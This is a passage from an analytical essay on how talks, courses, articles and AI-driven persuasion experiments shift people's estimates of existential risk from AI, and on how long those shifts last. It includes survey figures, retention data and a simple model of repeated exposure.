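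A more serious limitation is that the organisers chose people because they disagreed. The sceptics had already taken part in a four-month tournament in which other participants had incentives to persuade them, and had still given estimates below 1%. Anyone whom the tournament had persuaded to say 5% would not have qualified. The result is therefore much better evidence about committed sceptics than about an AI researcher who says 5% and has never looked into the subject.

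Despite their 0.12% estimate, the sceptics also accepted part of the case for concern. Their median probability that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. At one participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. The table gives the median answers for when any of these would first happen.

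| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in this time | 60% | 70% |

The two groups nearly agree when asked about a broader range of AI disasters over a thousand years. For such disasters before 2100, the concerned group's odds are only about 6.5 times the sceptics', whereas their odds of existential catastrophe were 208 times the sceptics' when the project ended. Broadening the question narrowed the gap far more than eight weeks of argument did. Karnofsky's essays could convince a sceptic that advanced AI will eventually do terrible damage, and the sceptic could still put the chance that it will wipe out humanity this century at 0.1%.

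## What do talks and courses do to the people who choose them?

Most people who hear the case for AI risk at length have chosen to, by attending a talk, joining a reading group or applying for a course. The AI safety community recruits from audiences like these, so their reactions probably resemble what its members once went through more closely than the reactions of sceptical superforecasters or paid survey-takers do. Their reactions are also harder to interpret, because people who spend an evening or a summer learning about AI risk were probably unusual to begin with.

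### An hour at Harvard

The best figures come from the Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author with Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, summarised the book's argument for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then interviewed him for about 35 minutes and raised objections that colleagues and people in AI safety had suggested. One was that language models might be better than earlier kinds of AI at working out what people value, because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for about 13 minutes.

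Most of the Harvard audience listened and did not argue with one another, so this is close to a test of exposure alone. A commenter proposed a similar test after the AI Impacts polls, in which objections seemed to lower people's estimates. The Harvard audience also heard objections, but Soares was there to answer them.

About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the survey both before and after. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine of the 89 (33%) moved to a higher range, 6 (7%) moved to a lower one and 54 (61%) stayed in the same range.

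Chance is a poor explanation for a split of 29 to 6. If people were equally likely to move up or down, a split at least this lopsided would occur about once in 8,500 times, according to a sign test. Kestin and Soares also calculate that the data are 3,734 times more likely under an 83% tendency to move upward than under an even one. They took the 83% from the same data (29 out of 35), so no other tendency could give a higher ratio. The ratio also doesn't show why people moved up, and it would be the same if they were being polite to the speaker.

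The rise multiplies the odds by about 1.3, which would move an AI researcher's estimate from 5% to 6.4%. A single article or video in the Existential Risk Observatory's first study multiplied the odds by about 1.6. The rise among the Harvard respondents was probably smaller partly because 82% of them had already heard at least a moderate amount about the arguments.

The paper's abstract gives a more dramatic figure, a rise in the median from 50% to 70%. Respondents chose ranges, and these numbers are the midpoints of the median ranges, which went from 40–60% to 60–80%. When many answers lie near the middle, a few people crossing the 60% line can move the median by a whole range. The share who put the risk at 40% or more rose only from 57% to 65%.

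Some people did move a long way, though. A mean rise of 6.4 points among 89 people comes to about 570 points in total. Neighbouring midpoints are between 10 and 20 points apart, so if everybody who moved had moved by one range, the total could not have been more than:

29 × 20 − 6 × 10 = 520

At least one person must therefore have jumped two ranges or more, for example from 20–40% to 60–80%.

### Newcomers moved most

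The size of the shift depended heavily on how much people said they had already heard about the arguments.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Stayed | Moved down | Mean shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

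The remaining respondent had heard nothing at all, and also moved up.

The fall among experts comes from two people, whose estimates each dropped by about one range. Kestin and Soares call the evidence for a downward trend weak, but suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the objections. Two estimates falling together hardly needs an explanation. These "experts" were people who rated their own knowledge of the arguments highly, so they may have little in common with the machine-learning researchers whom Field and Gates studied.

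The evidence for the overall pattern is much stronger. Less familiar participants tended to shift more, with a correlation of −0.38 between familiarity and shift. A correlation this strong would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. The natural interpretation is that newcomers had more to learn. Gates thought the interviews with AI researchers might have worked the same way.

The order of the questions could also have produced a link between low familiarity and large shifts, even if the two were unrelated. The survey asked about familiarity only after the event, so people whom the talk had just shaken might have decided, looking back, that they had known only a little, while those it left unmoved might have decided that they had heard it all before. This probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because people have some idea of whether they have read a book about AI risk,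 but asking about familiarity before the talk would have removed the doubt.

The groups had all arrived with similar estimates, which doesn't fit well with the idea that estimates keep rising with each new encounter with the topic. By the end, more familiar people tended to give lower estimates than less familiar ones (a correlation of −0.25). If every group started at about 50%, the people who had heard a little ended at around 62% and the experts at around 46%.

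An hour with Soares left newcomers more worried than people who had presumably spent far longer with the arguments. Perhaps newcomers' worry rises too far at first, then falls once they have had time to look for their own objections. Or perhaps the people who already knew the arguments differed from the start, and had read about AI risk because they enjoy arguing about it.

### More worried and more certain

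People also became surer of their answers. Mean confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and the share who felt very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. Confidence rose most, by 0.8 points, among those who had previously heard only a little about the subject. People whose estimates went up also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares treat as a sign that beliefs had really changed.

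It is a fairly weak sign. The correlation was only 0.29, and a person who goes along with the speaker on one question can easily do so on the next. An answer of 70% is also more definite than one of 50%, so some people may have reported more confidence only because they were no longer undecided. Confidence rose even among people whose estimates stayed the same, as one would expect if spending an hour on any subject makes people feel better informed about it.

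On the survey's other measure, 93% already agreed before the event that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which left little room for an increase. Afterwards, 96% agreed. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

### Who was in the room

The audience's 93% agreement was unusually high. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same sentence, and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. Some of the difference may come from the years in between, but most of it is probably because the audience chose to attend. People who already lean towards a speaker's view may be easier to persuade than the undergraduates who stayed away. They could also be harder to persuade, if they have already heard the best arguments.

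The measured rise may also be too high because 40 people answered the survey before the talk but not after it, and some may have left early because the talk did not impress them. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the mean rise among everyone who took the first survey would be 4.4 points instead of 6.4. To cancel the rise, those 40 people's estimates would have to have fallen by about 14 points on average, which seems unlikely for people who simply left.

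The lack of a control group matters more. The organisers told people that they would compare answers from before and after the talk, which strongly hinted at what they were looking for. Both researchers, Kestin and Soares, were on stage, and one of them had just made the argument. They point out that anonymous polling reduces the pressure to be agreeable, but accept that it can't remove it. They are open about most of these limits, and anyone can check their arithmetic. Still, it would be useful to repeat the survey at a talk by someone unconnected to the project. Giving it to the audience of a lecture in the same series on another subject, such as astronomy, would also show how much answers change when nobody has mentioned AI.

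### What courses ask their students

Neither BlueDot Impact, the main provider of introductory AI safety courses, nor the student reading groups, fellowships, summer schools and university courses described below seem to have published participants' risk estimates from before and after a course. Courses should be very well suited to measuring these estimates, because they give people far more time with the arguments than a talk does, and most organisers already collect an application form at the start and a feedback form at the end.

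In the summer of 2021, EA Cambridge, a local effective altruism group, ran an online course for 168 people. For seven weeks, they did about two hours of reading a week and met in small groups. At the end, 83 of them filled in a feedback form that asked how their perception of AI risk had changed. Of these, 42% said they were more concerned, 5% said they were less concerned and 49% reported no change.

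This is the sort of look-back question that Graham and Coppock found unreliable, and half the participants didn't answer it. If none of those who didn't answer became more concerned, the share of participants who did falls to 21%. Some of those who became more worried were struck by how few people work on the problem, or by the lack of concrete plans for solving it. These are reasonable grounds for a higher estimate, but a short summary of the standard argument would not provide them. Those who became less worried said that they now understood the subject better and had noticed how much researchers disagree.

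About half of the participants reported no change after seven weeks, possibly because they already took AI risk seriously when they started. Looking back, they put their initial chance of pursuing a career in AI safety at 57.5% on average.

In the summer of 2022, the Center for AI Safety admitted just over 100 students, most of them undergraduates, to a more intense ten-week programme on machine learning and safety. Nearly half of those who finished spent more than 30 hours a week on it. Woodside, who managed the programme, reports that 44 of the 63 graduates said it had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said less important. Every graduate answered, because they had to complete the survey to receive the last of their stipend.

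But 41 students had dropped out by then. If none of them had changed their minds, the share who came to see the problem as more important would be 42% instead of 70%. These figures also cover how important students thought the problem was, not how probable they thought a catastrophe was. Woodside asked the graduates how probable they thought an AI catastrophe was, but gives no figure from the start of the summer, which a question on the application form would have provided.

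Before the programme, two thirds of these students had read a book on AI safety, and 90% had had some contact with the field or with effective altruism. Woodside later thought the course should have included more counterarguments, such as Grace's.

Other organisers asked about different things:

- Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, reviews a BlueDot course by its attendance, the ratings of its readings, the quality of its projects and how well participants understood the material.
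- ERA, which ran an eight-week fellowship on existential risk in 2023 with 34 speaker events and several discussion groups, asked how satisfied fellows were with what they had learned. The mean was 8.4 out of 10.
- University of Chicago Magazine describes a course called "Are We Doomed?", and judges from the final projects, which included a "recipe" for clean water, that many students left with hope. A student can feel hopeful and still put the risk at 20%.

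Harvard's autumn 2025 course on AI safety produced similar evidence. Of the 65 students, 44 submitted evaluations, mostly about teaching, readings and workload (Harvard, 2025). Asked how the course had changed them, one student reported learning "cautious optimism" in place of fear, and another reported a stronger desire to work in AI safety. A third, who was not very scared of AI to begin with, enjoyed the course but did not feel inspired to change research fields. Three comments are too few to show which reaction was typical.

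This course would be a good place to measure its effect properly, because 14 students gave a degree requirement as a reason for enrolling. They may still have picked it from several options, but they are probably less self-selected than people who apply to a summer programme about preventing catastrophe.

A long course may also spend less time on the case for catastrophe than its length suggests. Windows on Theory's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) lists course questions ranging from the benefits of AI to lessons from aviation, with catastrophic capabilities as one subject among several. Jones writes that the BlueDot course often failed to get participants to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks. Much of that course taught techniques for making AI safer, and someone can learn how these work without forming a view on whether they will be enough.

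### Counting careers

Organisers of these programmes have been much more interested in what people do next. Esben, reporting on an alignment hackathon in 2022, says participants' stated probability of working in alignment rose by an average of 12.5%. The organisers of the Alignment Jam hackathons did survey attitudes to AI safety before and after an event, but offered to share the results only privately.

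In 2022, the founders of BlueDot Impact accepted 342 people onto an alignment course. BlueDot estimates from the applications that 18 of them (5%) were already working on AI safety. Two years later, the team surveyed the alumni and searched for all 342 online, reading LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety. They concluded that 123 were by then working on it roughly full-time. They give this as 37%, though 123 out of 342 is nearer 36%.

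The sevenfold increase is weak evidence that the course persuaded people, because 85 of the 105 people who had entered the field had already said in their applications that they wanted to work in it. BlueDot Impact claims to have changed the direction of most of the other 20, which is about 6% of the class, and to have helped the 85. Some of the 85 would surely have found jobs anyway, especially as ChatGPT came out that November and interest in the subject rose sharply.

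None of this measures how anyone's risk estimate changed. One person might enter the field with an estimate of 5% because they think a one-in-twenty chance of extinction is high enough to act on. Another might go from 5% to 40% but keep their job at a bank because they have a mortgage. The 20 who changed direction could have done so mainly because they met people they liked and found the technical problems interesting.

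It makes sense for BlueDot to track careers, since it is trying to produce them. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* describes the organisation as running a talent pipeline as well as a course, with staff who look out for promising participants and introduce them to employers. As a result, BlueDot can say very little about how worried the more than 10,000 people it has taught since 2022 became, though it can say a good deal about where they went.

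### Reading, talking and getting in

Better surveys alone would not isolate the effect of exposure to the arguments, because the courses combine reading with group discussion. *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* describes the original design, in which organisers put participants into groups of four to six with similar prior knowledge. Each group met a facilitator for an hour and a half every week to discuss the readings. The current version is similar. Participants read and write for two to three hours, then spend two hours on a video call with about eight peers and an AI safety expert.

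If estimates rose over such a course, the cause might be the readings, the facilitator or the other participants. A group that has applied to learn about preventing an AI disaster very likely leans towards concern already, so group polarization could raise its members' estimates. Some participants in the 2021 course said the meetings helped them see the risk as a real concern because people there took it seriously and did not treat it as science fiction. That might be polarization, or it might be a sensible correction by people who had dismissed the idea only because it sounded silly.

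Discussion also affects how much people read. Participants in the 2021 and 2024 courses valued the meetings partly because they felt obliged to do the readings beforehand. If an experimenter gave the same reading list to people with no group to meet, many would probably read less of it. A smaller shift in their estimates could then be due to either the lack of discussion or the reading they skipped.

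Selection happens at each stage, because students are more likely to go on from an introductory reading group to a workshop if the group interested them. *Are we cooked?*, a participant's account of a 2026 workshop for Harvard and MIT students, describes the workshop as taking people who have shown interest through reading groups and surrounding them with like-minded others. The students who reach a fellowship could therefore have far higher estimates than the original group, even if no stage changed anyone's mind.

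Some people choose a talk or course for reasons other than worry about AI. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* reports success with outreach that stressed the technically interesting parts of alignment over its altruistic importance. Students who came out of technical interest may have started with lower estimates of the risk than students who came because they were worried.

Organisers could separate some of these influences quite easily. They could ask for a risk estimate before the reading, after the reading but before the meeting, and again after the meeting. The first change would come from reading and the second mostly from discussion. This would work best in the first week, because later on everyone reads with the previous conversation in mind. BlueDot could also ask accepted applicants to start at randomly chosen times, and use those still waiting as a control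 group for those who have finished. Everyone in both groups would have applied and been accepted, so selection could not explain a difference between them.

### Two participants

One person who took BlueDot's course moved from 10% to 50% after three sessions, multiplying their odds by nine. The sessions had covered how developers train models, real failures of alignment and hypothetical catastrophes. The participant was most struck by how inevitable escalation seemed when the group imagined the sudden release of a human-level AI agent, followed by mass unemployment or an arms race. They stopped at 50% because current models seemed friendly and some companies were working hard on safety. They had already left their job, hoping to find work in AI safety. Because the scenario came up in a group, even this jump can't clearly be attributed to exposure to the arguments alone.

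Another participant wrote about the alignment course in a thread that a forum user called Clifford had opened for people who had finished it. They said it was well worth the time as an introduction to the field. They had hoped for more on whether AI is an existential risk at all, but wrote that the course contained little of that, "so it didn't change my mind much".

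## How long do the shifts last?

A shift that disappears within a month can't explain the estimates of people who have worried about AI for years. Yet almost every study of AI risk measured people's answers only once after exposure, usually within minutes. Kestin and Soares polled their audience at the end of the Harvard talk. Field, the AI Impacts pollsters and the Existential Risk Observatory all collected both answers in a single survey. The Observatory did so again for *AI X-risk in the News*, its report on the seven items from April 2023. Nobody seems to have asked the same people for a new risk estimate weeks or months later.

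The missing quantity is the retained share, the fraction of an immediate shift that remains at a later measurement. If an article immediately raises estimates by 8 points, and its readers are still 2 points above a control group three months later, the retained share is 25%.

### Six months after an interview

Gates came closest to measuring how long the shifts last, with a follow-up email described in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*. About half of the AI researchers reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, but Gates had no earlier risk estimates to compare with, so we can't tell how much of any initial shift remained.

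The answers also don't closely match whether researchers had been persuaded. Of the 19 researchers who had said in the interview that they hadn't changed their mind about anything, 37% later reported a lasting effect. Among researchers who had called the argument about misaligned goals valid, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the rest. That difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that "lasting effect" meant "still convinced". Some researchers who rejected the argument may have found it interesting and kept thinking about it.

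A better question for Gates's follow-up email would have been the earlier one about when, if ever, very general AI would happen. According to *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, 9 of the 30 people who said at some point that it would never happen also gave an estimate of when it might. In the four cases that the analysts checked, the estimate came after the "never". Repeating the question would have shown whether these people had gone back to "never".

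### Where "about half" comes from

Otto acknowledges that the Existential Risk Observatory's first study did not look at duration, but says that about half of the effects measured in previous research tend to persist. An earlier post on the Observatory's 2021 results gives more detail, saying that 15–20% of readers change their opinion after reading an op-ed and that about half of these changes last.

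Both figures appear to rest on a study of American political opinion. For *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) randomly assigned 3,571 online workers to read one of five published op-eds or nothing. The op-eds argued for libertarian positions, such as a flat tax and private health insurance for veterans. Reading one took two to four minutes and moved the average answer on its subject by 0.4 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers asked the same questions again after 10 days, when 84% responded, and after 30 days, when 69% did. Both times, the effects were about half their original size.

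Coppock, Ekins and Kirby also ran the experiment on 2,181 journalists, congressional staff, academics, financiers and other professionals, 1,358 of whom answered again after 10 days. *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)* gives the average immediate effect in this group as 0.28 standard deviations, compared with 0.52 for the online workers. Again, about half of the effect remained after 10 days. This suggests that well-informed people change their minds less but that the change doesn't necessarily fade faster, which is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to persuade AI researchers.

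The study is good, but the Observatory overstates what it shows in two ways. First, Coppock and colleagues measured opinions about policy. Their closest measure to a risk estimate was a question about whether climate change is a crisis or not a problem at all, and the climate op-ed had the smallest effect of the five on the online workers. Second, they found that half of the *average effect* lasted, which the Observatory restated as half of the *changes* lasting. Every reader's opinion might have moved halfway back, or half of those who changed their opinions might have kept the whole change while the others lost it. The second possibility would be much better for someone trying to recruit people to a cause.

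### After a month and after ten months

In three experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults talk with a language model that argued for one side of a political issue. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the first experiment, the team contacted people again a month later and found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

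Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the longest follow-up, for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, they asked participants for their opinions again, and 2,782 answered. The effect of talking with an AI had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. For human persuaders, it had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

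| Exposure | People who answered again | Delay | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Op-ed, professionals | 1,358 | 10 days | About 50% |
| Op-ed, online workers | 2,451 | 30 days | About 50% |
| Conversation with GPT-4o | British adults from the first experiment | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Conversation with an AI | 2,782, including the row below | 5–10 months (median 10) | 14% |
| Conversation with a human persuader | Included in the row above | 5–10 months (median 10) | 5% |

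The estimates in the last two rows are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals for the share of the effect that remained run from about 3% to 26% for the AI and up to 26% for the humans. So there is little reason to think that people forget a human's arguments faster than an AI's.

The experiments in the table differ in subject, country and method, so their results shouldn't be joined into a single curve. In all of them, though, a substantial part of the effect fades quickly, and the ten-month result suggests that most of what remains after one month fades too. The rate of loss changes over time. Coppock and colleagues found that about half of the effect of op-eds remained after 30 days, whereas only an eighth would have remained if it had kept halving every 10 days.

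Changes in behaviour may last no longer than changes in opinion. In a separate experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI ask people to give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, which raised the average gift by 21 pence. When the same people could donate again about four and a half months later, the earlier request had no detectable effect.

### The conspiracy exception

In one well-known line of research, the change in belief barely faded. In experiments published in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 then argued against those reasons. Belief fell by about a fifth on average and was still that much lower two months later.

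In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two new experiments with 2,193 participants to try to find out why this works, changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The AI was about as persuasive when participants knew it was meant to change their minds, when the exchange was framed as a debate, when its replies were half as long and when it sent a single tailored message instead of conversing. It was much less persuasive only when told not to use evidence or arguments.

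These tests explain why belief dropped immediately, but not why the drop lasted. A plausible explanation is that the AI answered the particular reasons each person had given. If someone believes in a plot because of a photograph and learns that the photograph shows something else, they lose a reason for the belief, and forgetting who told them won't restore that reason.

Some sceptics about AI risk might respond in the same way. A researcher who gives a low estimate only because "we could always switch it off" might permanently change it after hearing a good reply. But somebody who says 24% because the survey required a number has no comparable reason to refute. The evidence also differs, because a debunker can point to documents about whether something happened, while the case for extinction from AI relies heavily on predictions.

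### Why effects fade

Some of the shift may fade without people's beliefs changing. Coppock and colleagues suggest that an op-ed gives people information and also puts certain considerations at the front of their minds. The second effect wears off within days and the first lasts, which would explain the early drop and the stability after it. Demand effects should also shrink once people answer a plain survey with no persuasive article in front of them.

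This affects how to interpret a retained share. Suppose that 3 of the 6.8 points in the Observatory's first study came from participants guessing what the researchers wanted, and that a month later estimates were still 3.4 points above where they started. The retained share would be 50%, but only 3.8 points were ever a change of belief, and about 90% of that would have lasted. A delayed measurement therefore also helps show whether beliefs changed at all, because any remaining shift is harder to attribute to participants trying to please the researchers. Hackenburg and colleagues make the same point about the effects they found months later.

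Real changes of belief fade too. People forget arguments, particularly the steps in the middle, and may remember only that somebody was worried about AI. They also hear objections. Those in the AI Impacts polls took seconds to read and seemed to more than cancel the argument above them, and a person has many more chances to meet such objections in a year. People who have long given the same answer to a question may also go back to it when nobody is arguing with them.

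An effect can also seem to fade because the control group later hears similar information elsewhere and catches up. Suppose an article raises its readers' average estimate from 15% to 20%, where it stays, while a year of alarming news raises the control group's from 15% to 19%. The measured effect drops from 5 points to 1, a retained share of 20%, even though the readers' average hasn't fallen.

### What makes them last

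Factual content is the best-supported explanation for why shifts last, though most of that evidence is about what persuades people initially. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI told to provide information was 27% more persuasive than one told only to be as persuasive as it could. In the 2026 experiments, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well. Inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones, so a belief based on many such claims may not be well founded.

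Coppock and colleagues think the effects of information last longer than a text's other effects. If so, the effects of the four-line summaries in the AI Impacts polls and the five headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments should fade quickly, because these texts contain very little information. The Observatory's longer articles should have more lasting effects. The effect of Johanna's frightening article may fade faster than its length suggests, because readers may not stay frightened for long.

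The case for active engagement is weaker. Psychologists have often found that opinions last longer when people have thought carefully about the arguments. But the AI's effect did not fade faster than the humans', even though its long, rapid messages may have left people less time to come up with objections. In the 2025 experiments, talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it. But the single tailored message about conspiracies did about as well as a dialogue, so answering a person's actual reasons may matter more than letting them talk.

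Repetition probably matters most outside the laboratory, but these experiments provide little evidence about it because they measured the effect of one text or conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the real influence of persuasive AI may depend on how often people talk with it. Someone who reads about AI risk every week doesn't have a ten-month gap in which the effect can fade.

### Would a risk estimate fade faster or slower?

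A person's opinion about a flat tax is supported in part by their party, their income and their friends' views. Many people have no similar support for their estimate of extinction from AI, so a number they came up with during a survey may not last until the following week. They might remember the article well and still answer 10% again, because they never connected the argument to a particular probability. This is the main reason to expect these shifts to fade faster than those in the table.

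People also get no feedback on their estimates of AI risk. A forecaster who predicts elections finds out every few years how well they did, but nobody will ever observe that 20% was a better estimate of the risk than 13%. Experience neither confirms nor refutes a raised estimate, so a person who expects disaster by 2100 can go on expecting it for decades.

Other considerations favour slower fading. An article may mainly give newcomers the idea that serious scientists think AI could kill everyone, which is surprising, easy to remember and hard to unlearn. The op-eds, in contrast, mostly added to debates that readers already knew about. Current events may also remind readers of the argument. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that faster progress in AI, and heavy coverage of AI systems misbehaving in the summer of 2026, helped to raise the share of Americans who name AI unprompted as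 an extinction risk. But such news would also reach any control group, so a follow-up study today could find a low retained share even among people who are more worried than ever.

The figures for political opinion seem a reasonable starting point for the public, with a lot of uncertainty in both directions. If they apply, the 6.8-point rise in the Observatory's first study would have shrunk to between 2.4 and 3.4 points after a month, and to 1 point or less after ten months. The rise left after a month would multiply the original odds by 1.2 to 1.3, and the rise left after ten months would multiply them by less than 1.1. The Harvard audience might keep more of its 6.4 points, since people who attend such a talk are more likely to buy the book or argue about it with friends. The remaining rise would then reflect both the talk and everything it led them to read.

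*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) describes an experiment on correcting misconceptions whose design could measure all this without much difficulty. Participants discussed their misconception with an AI, discussed something neutral with it or read a textbook passage. They then answered the same 16 questions immediately, after 10 days and after two months. At 10 days, 359 people came back, and no group had lost more than 7% of its members. The same design with a risk estimate in place of the 16 questions would show how much of the shift lasts after reading and after conversation, and whether everyone keeps a little of it or a few people keep all of it.

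## Could exposure alone produce the AI safety community's estimates?

No study has followed people through years of reading about AI risk on their own, so any answer has to extrapolate from the effects of single articles, talks and paragraphs. How much estimates would change over those years depends on how the effects of repeated exposure add up, and on whether a few readers respond much more strongly than the rest.

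### How many articles is the gap worth?

A reasonable target is 20%, the median final estimate among "concerned" participants in the adversarial collaboration. This is slightly easier to reach than the 25% from the 2026 summit. To move an AI researcher from 5% (odds of 0.05/0.95 = 0.0526) to 20% (odds of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25), reading would have to multiply their odds by 4.75. The median sceptic in the same project finished at 0.12% (odds of 0.0012) and would need a factor of about 208 to reach 20%.

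The table puts three of the measured shifts on the same scale. The last two columns show how many times each shift would have to occur to close the gap, assuming each repetition has the full effect and the effects don't fade.

| Exposure | Mean estimate | Odds | Factor | Repeats from 5% to 20% | Repeats from 0.12% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One news item (Existential Risk Observatory's first study) | 13.5% to 20.3% | 0.156 to 0.255 | 1.63 | 3.2 | 11 |
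| Harvard talk | 50.5% to 56.9% | 1.020 to 1.320 | 1.29 | 6.0 | 21 |
| One-paragraph argument (AI Impacts) | 24% to 25.3% | 0.316 to 0.339 | 1.07 | 22 | 76 |

Multiplying by 1.63 three times gives 4.3 and four times gives 7.1, so a factor of 4.75 takes slightly more than three news items. Many people read more than that in a month, which makes the gap between a typical AI researcher and the safety community look quite small, although sceptics are much farther from the safety community.

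The factors are calculated from group averages, so they can understate how much each person's odds changed. If one person starts at 1% and another at 50%, and the odds double for both, their estimates become 2% and 67%. Their mean rises from 25.5% to 34.3%, but the odds of that mean grow by a factor of only 1.5.

A factor calculated from mean estimates can also overstate the change. If ten people start at 5% and one of them jumps to 70%, the mean rises to 11.5% and the corresponding odds grow by a factor of about 2.5, although the other nine didn't change their estimates. The factors are only rough guides until somebody averages the changes in each person's log odds instead.

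### What happens when people keep reading

People forget some of what they read, but they also read more. A simple model can combine the two using the logarithm of the odds, because multiplying the odds by the same factor each time adds the same amount, s, to their logarithm. For the news items, s is the natural logarithm of 1.63, or 0.49.

Suppose that a share r of everything a person has gained so far survives until the next exposure. If the total right after one exposure is T, it has fallen to rT by the next one, which then adds s. The total stops growing when the new gain exactly replaces what the person lost:

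T = rT + s, so T = s / (1 − r)

With r = 0.5, the total levels off at 0.49/0.5 = 0.98, which multiplies the original odds by about 2.7. A researcher who starts at 5% gets to 7.9% after one article, 9.9% after two and 11.0% after three. However many more they read, they never get past about 12%, which is less than half of the 15-point rise needed to reach 20%.

The result depends heavily on r, however.

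| Share kept until the next exposure (r) | Start at 5%, news items | Start at 5%, Harvard talks | Start at 0.12%, news items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 8.5% | 6.6% | 0.21% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 8.1% | 0.32% |
| 0.7 | 21% | 11% | 0.61% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 16% | 1.4% |
| 0.9 | 88% | 41% | 14% |

The news items would raise a researcher's estimate from 5% to 20% if about 69% of the gain survived each interval between items. In the experiments on political opinion, about half of an effect remained after a month and 14% after ten months. Someone who reads about AI risk every few days has much less time to forget, so the surviving share could easily be above 69% for them and well below it for someone who sees one article a year.

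A single value of r is also too simple, because effects seem to fade quickly at first and slowly later. Suppose half of each article's effect disappears within days and the rest shrinks by 13% a month. These numbers are invented, but they roughly match the measured fading. After a couple of years of monthly articles, the researcher who started at 5% would be at about 21% between articles and 31% right after one, so under these assumptions exposure alone could close the gap.

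### The twentieth article

In the model so far, the twentieth article persuades a reader as much as the first. This is implausible because most articles about AI risk repeat a handful of arguments, and under Bayes' rule, hearing the same evidence again gives a person no reason to multiply their odds again.

If each article had half the effect of the one before and people forgot nothing, the total effect would be s × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ...), or 2s, which would again raise an estimate of 5% to about 12%. If people also lost half of their total between articles, the estimate would peak at 7.9% and fall below 6% by the fifth article. This second calculation probably underestimates the effect of later articles, since an argument that someone has half forgotten can persuade them again. But an article that only restores what the reader has forgotten can't raise their estimate above its level after the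 first article.

The effect of exposure then depends on how many *different* arguments a person meets and how well each one deals with their objections. The ten short arguments on Grace and Young's list each multiplied the odds by 1.07 on average. If a researcher read all ten, forgot nothing and responded to each as if it were independent of the others, their estimate would rise from 5% to 9.6%. Several of the arguments share premises, so the real increase should be smaller for texts this short. A book that defended those premises could raise the estimate more.

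Demand effects would lower the ceiling further. If they account for 3 of the 6.8 points in the Observatory's study, the factor per article is 1.34, and the basic model with r = 0.5 levels off below 9%.

### Do people who know the arguments fit the model?

The Harvard results fit the idea that the effect shrinks with exposure. If every group started at about 50%, the talk multiplied the odds by 1.63 for people who had heard "a little", the same factor as for the news items, and by 1.13 for those who had heard "a great deal".

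The model also predicts that the familiar people would arrive with higher estimates. Kestin and Soares found no significant sign of this, but that is only weak evidence against the model, because a small gap could easily have gone unnoticed. If the familiar people had kept half of a newcomer's gain, they would have arrived at about 56% instead of 50%. Individual estimates probably had a standard deviation of nearly 30 points, so the difference between groups of 15 and 32 people is uncertain by about 9 points either way.

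Kestin and Soares also found that people's estimates before the talk did not significantly predict who shifted. If people already familiar with the arguments moved less because the arguments had already raised their estimates, leaving little room for a further rise, then people with high estimates should generally have moved less than people with low ones. Having heard the arguments seems to have mattered more than having accepted them, which suggests that some familiar people had considered the case and discounted it.

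In Field's survey, familiarity and concern went together, but the few safety researchers in the sample could account for most of the link. Apparently only seven answered, since their averages are all multiples of one seventh. They also differed from their colleagues on questions that the case for catastrophe doesn't obviously settle. Their average agreement that current machine-learning methods can produce human-level AI was 3.57 out of 5, compared with 2.40 for academics. They also agreed more strongly, by a full point, that some current or future AI systems may have a welfare that people should care about. Reading could have changed their minds on these questions too, but the pattern looks at least as much like a difference in who enters each field.

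The basic model has the most trouble explaining the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration. With r = 0.5, it predicts that heavy reading would raise their estimate from 0.10% to about 0.27%, but it rose only to 0.12% after a median of 80 hours. The model could still be right if the arguments had already had most of their effect on these people during the earlier tournament. In that case, their estimates show that people can remain far below 1% even after the arguments have had most of their effect.

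### A few readers who move a lot

So far the model has assumed that all readers respond alike. The average response matters much less if the community consists of the people who responded most strongly.

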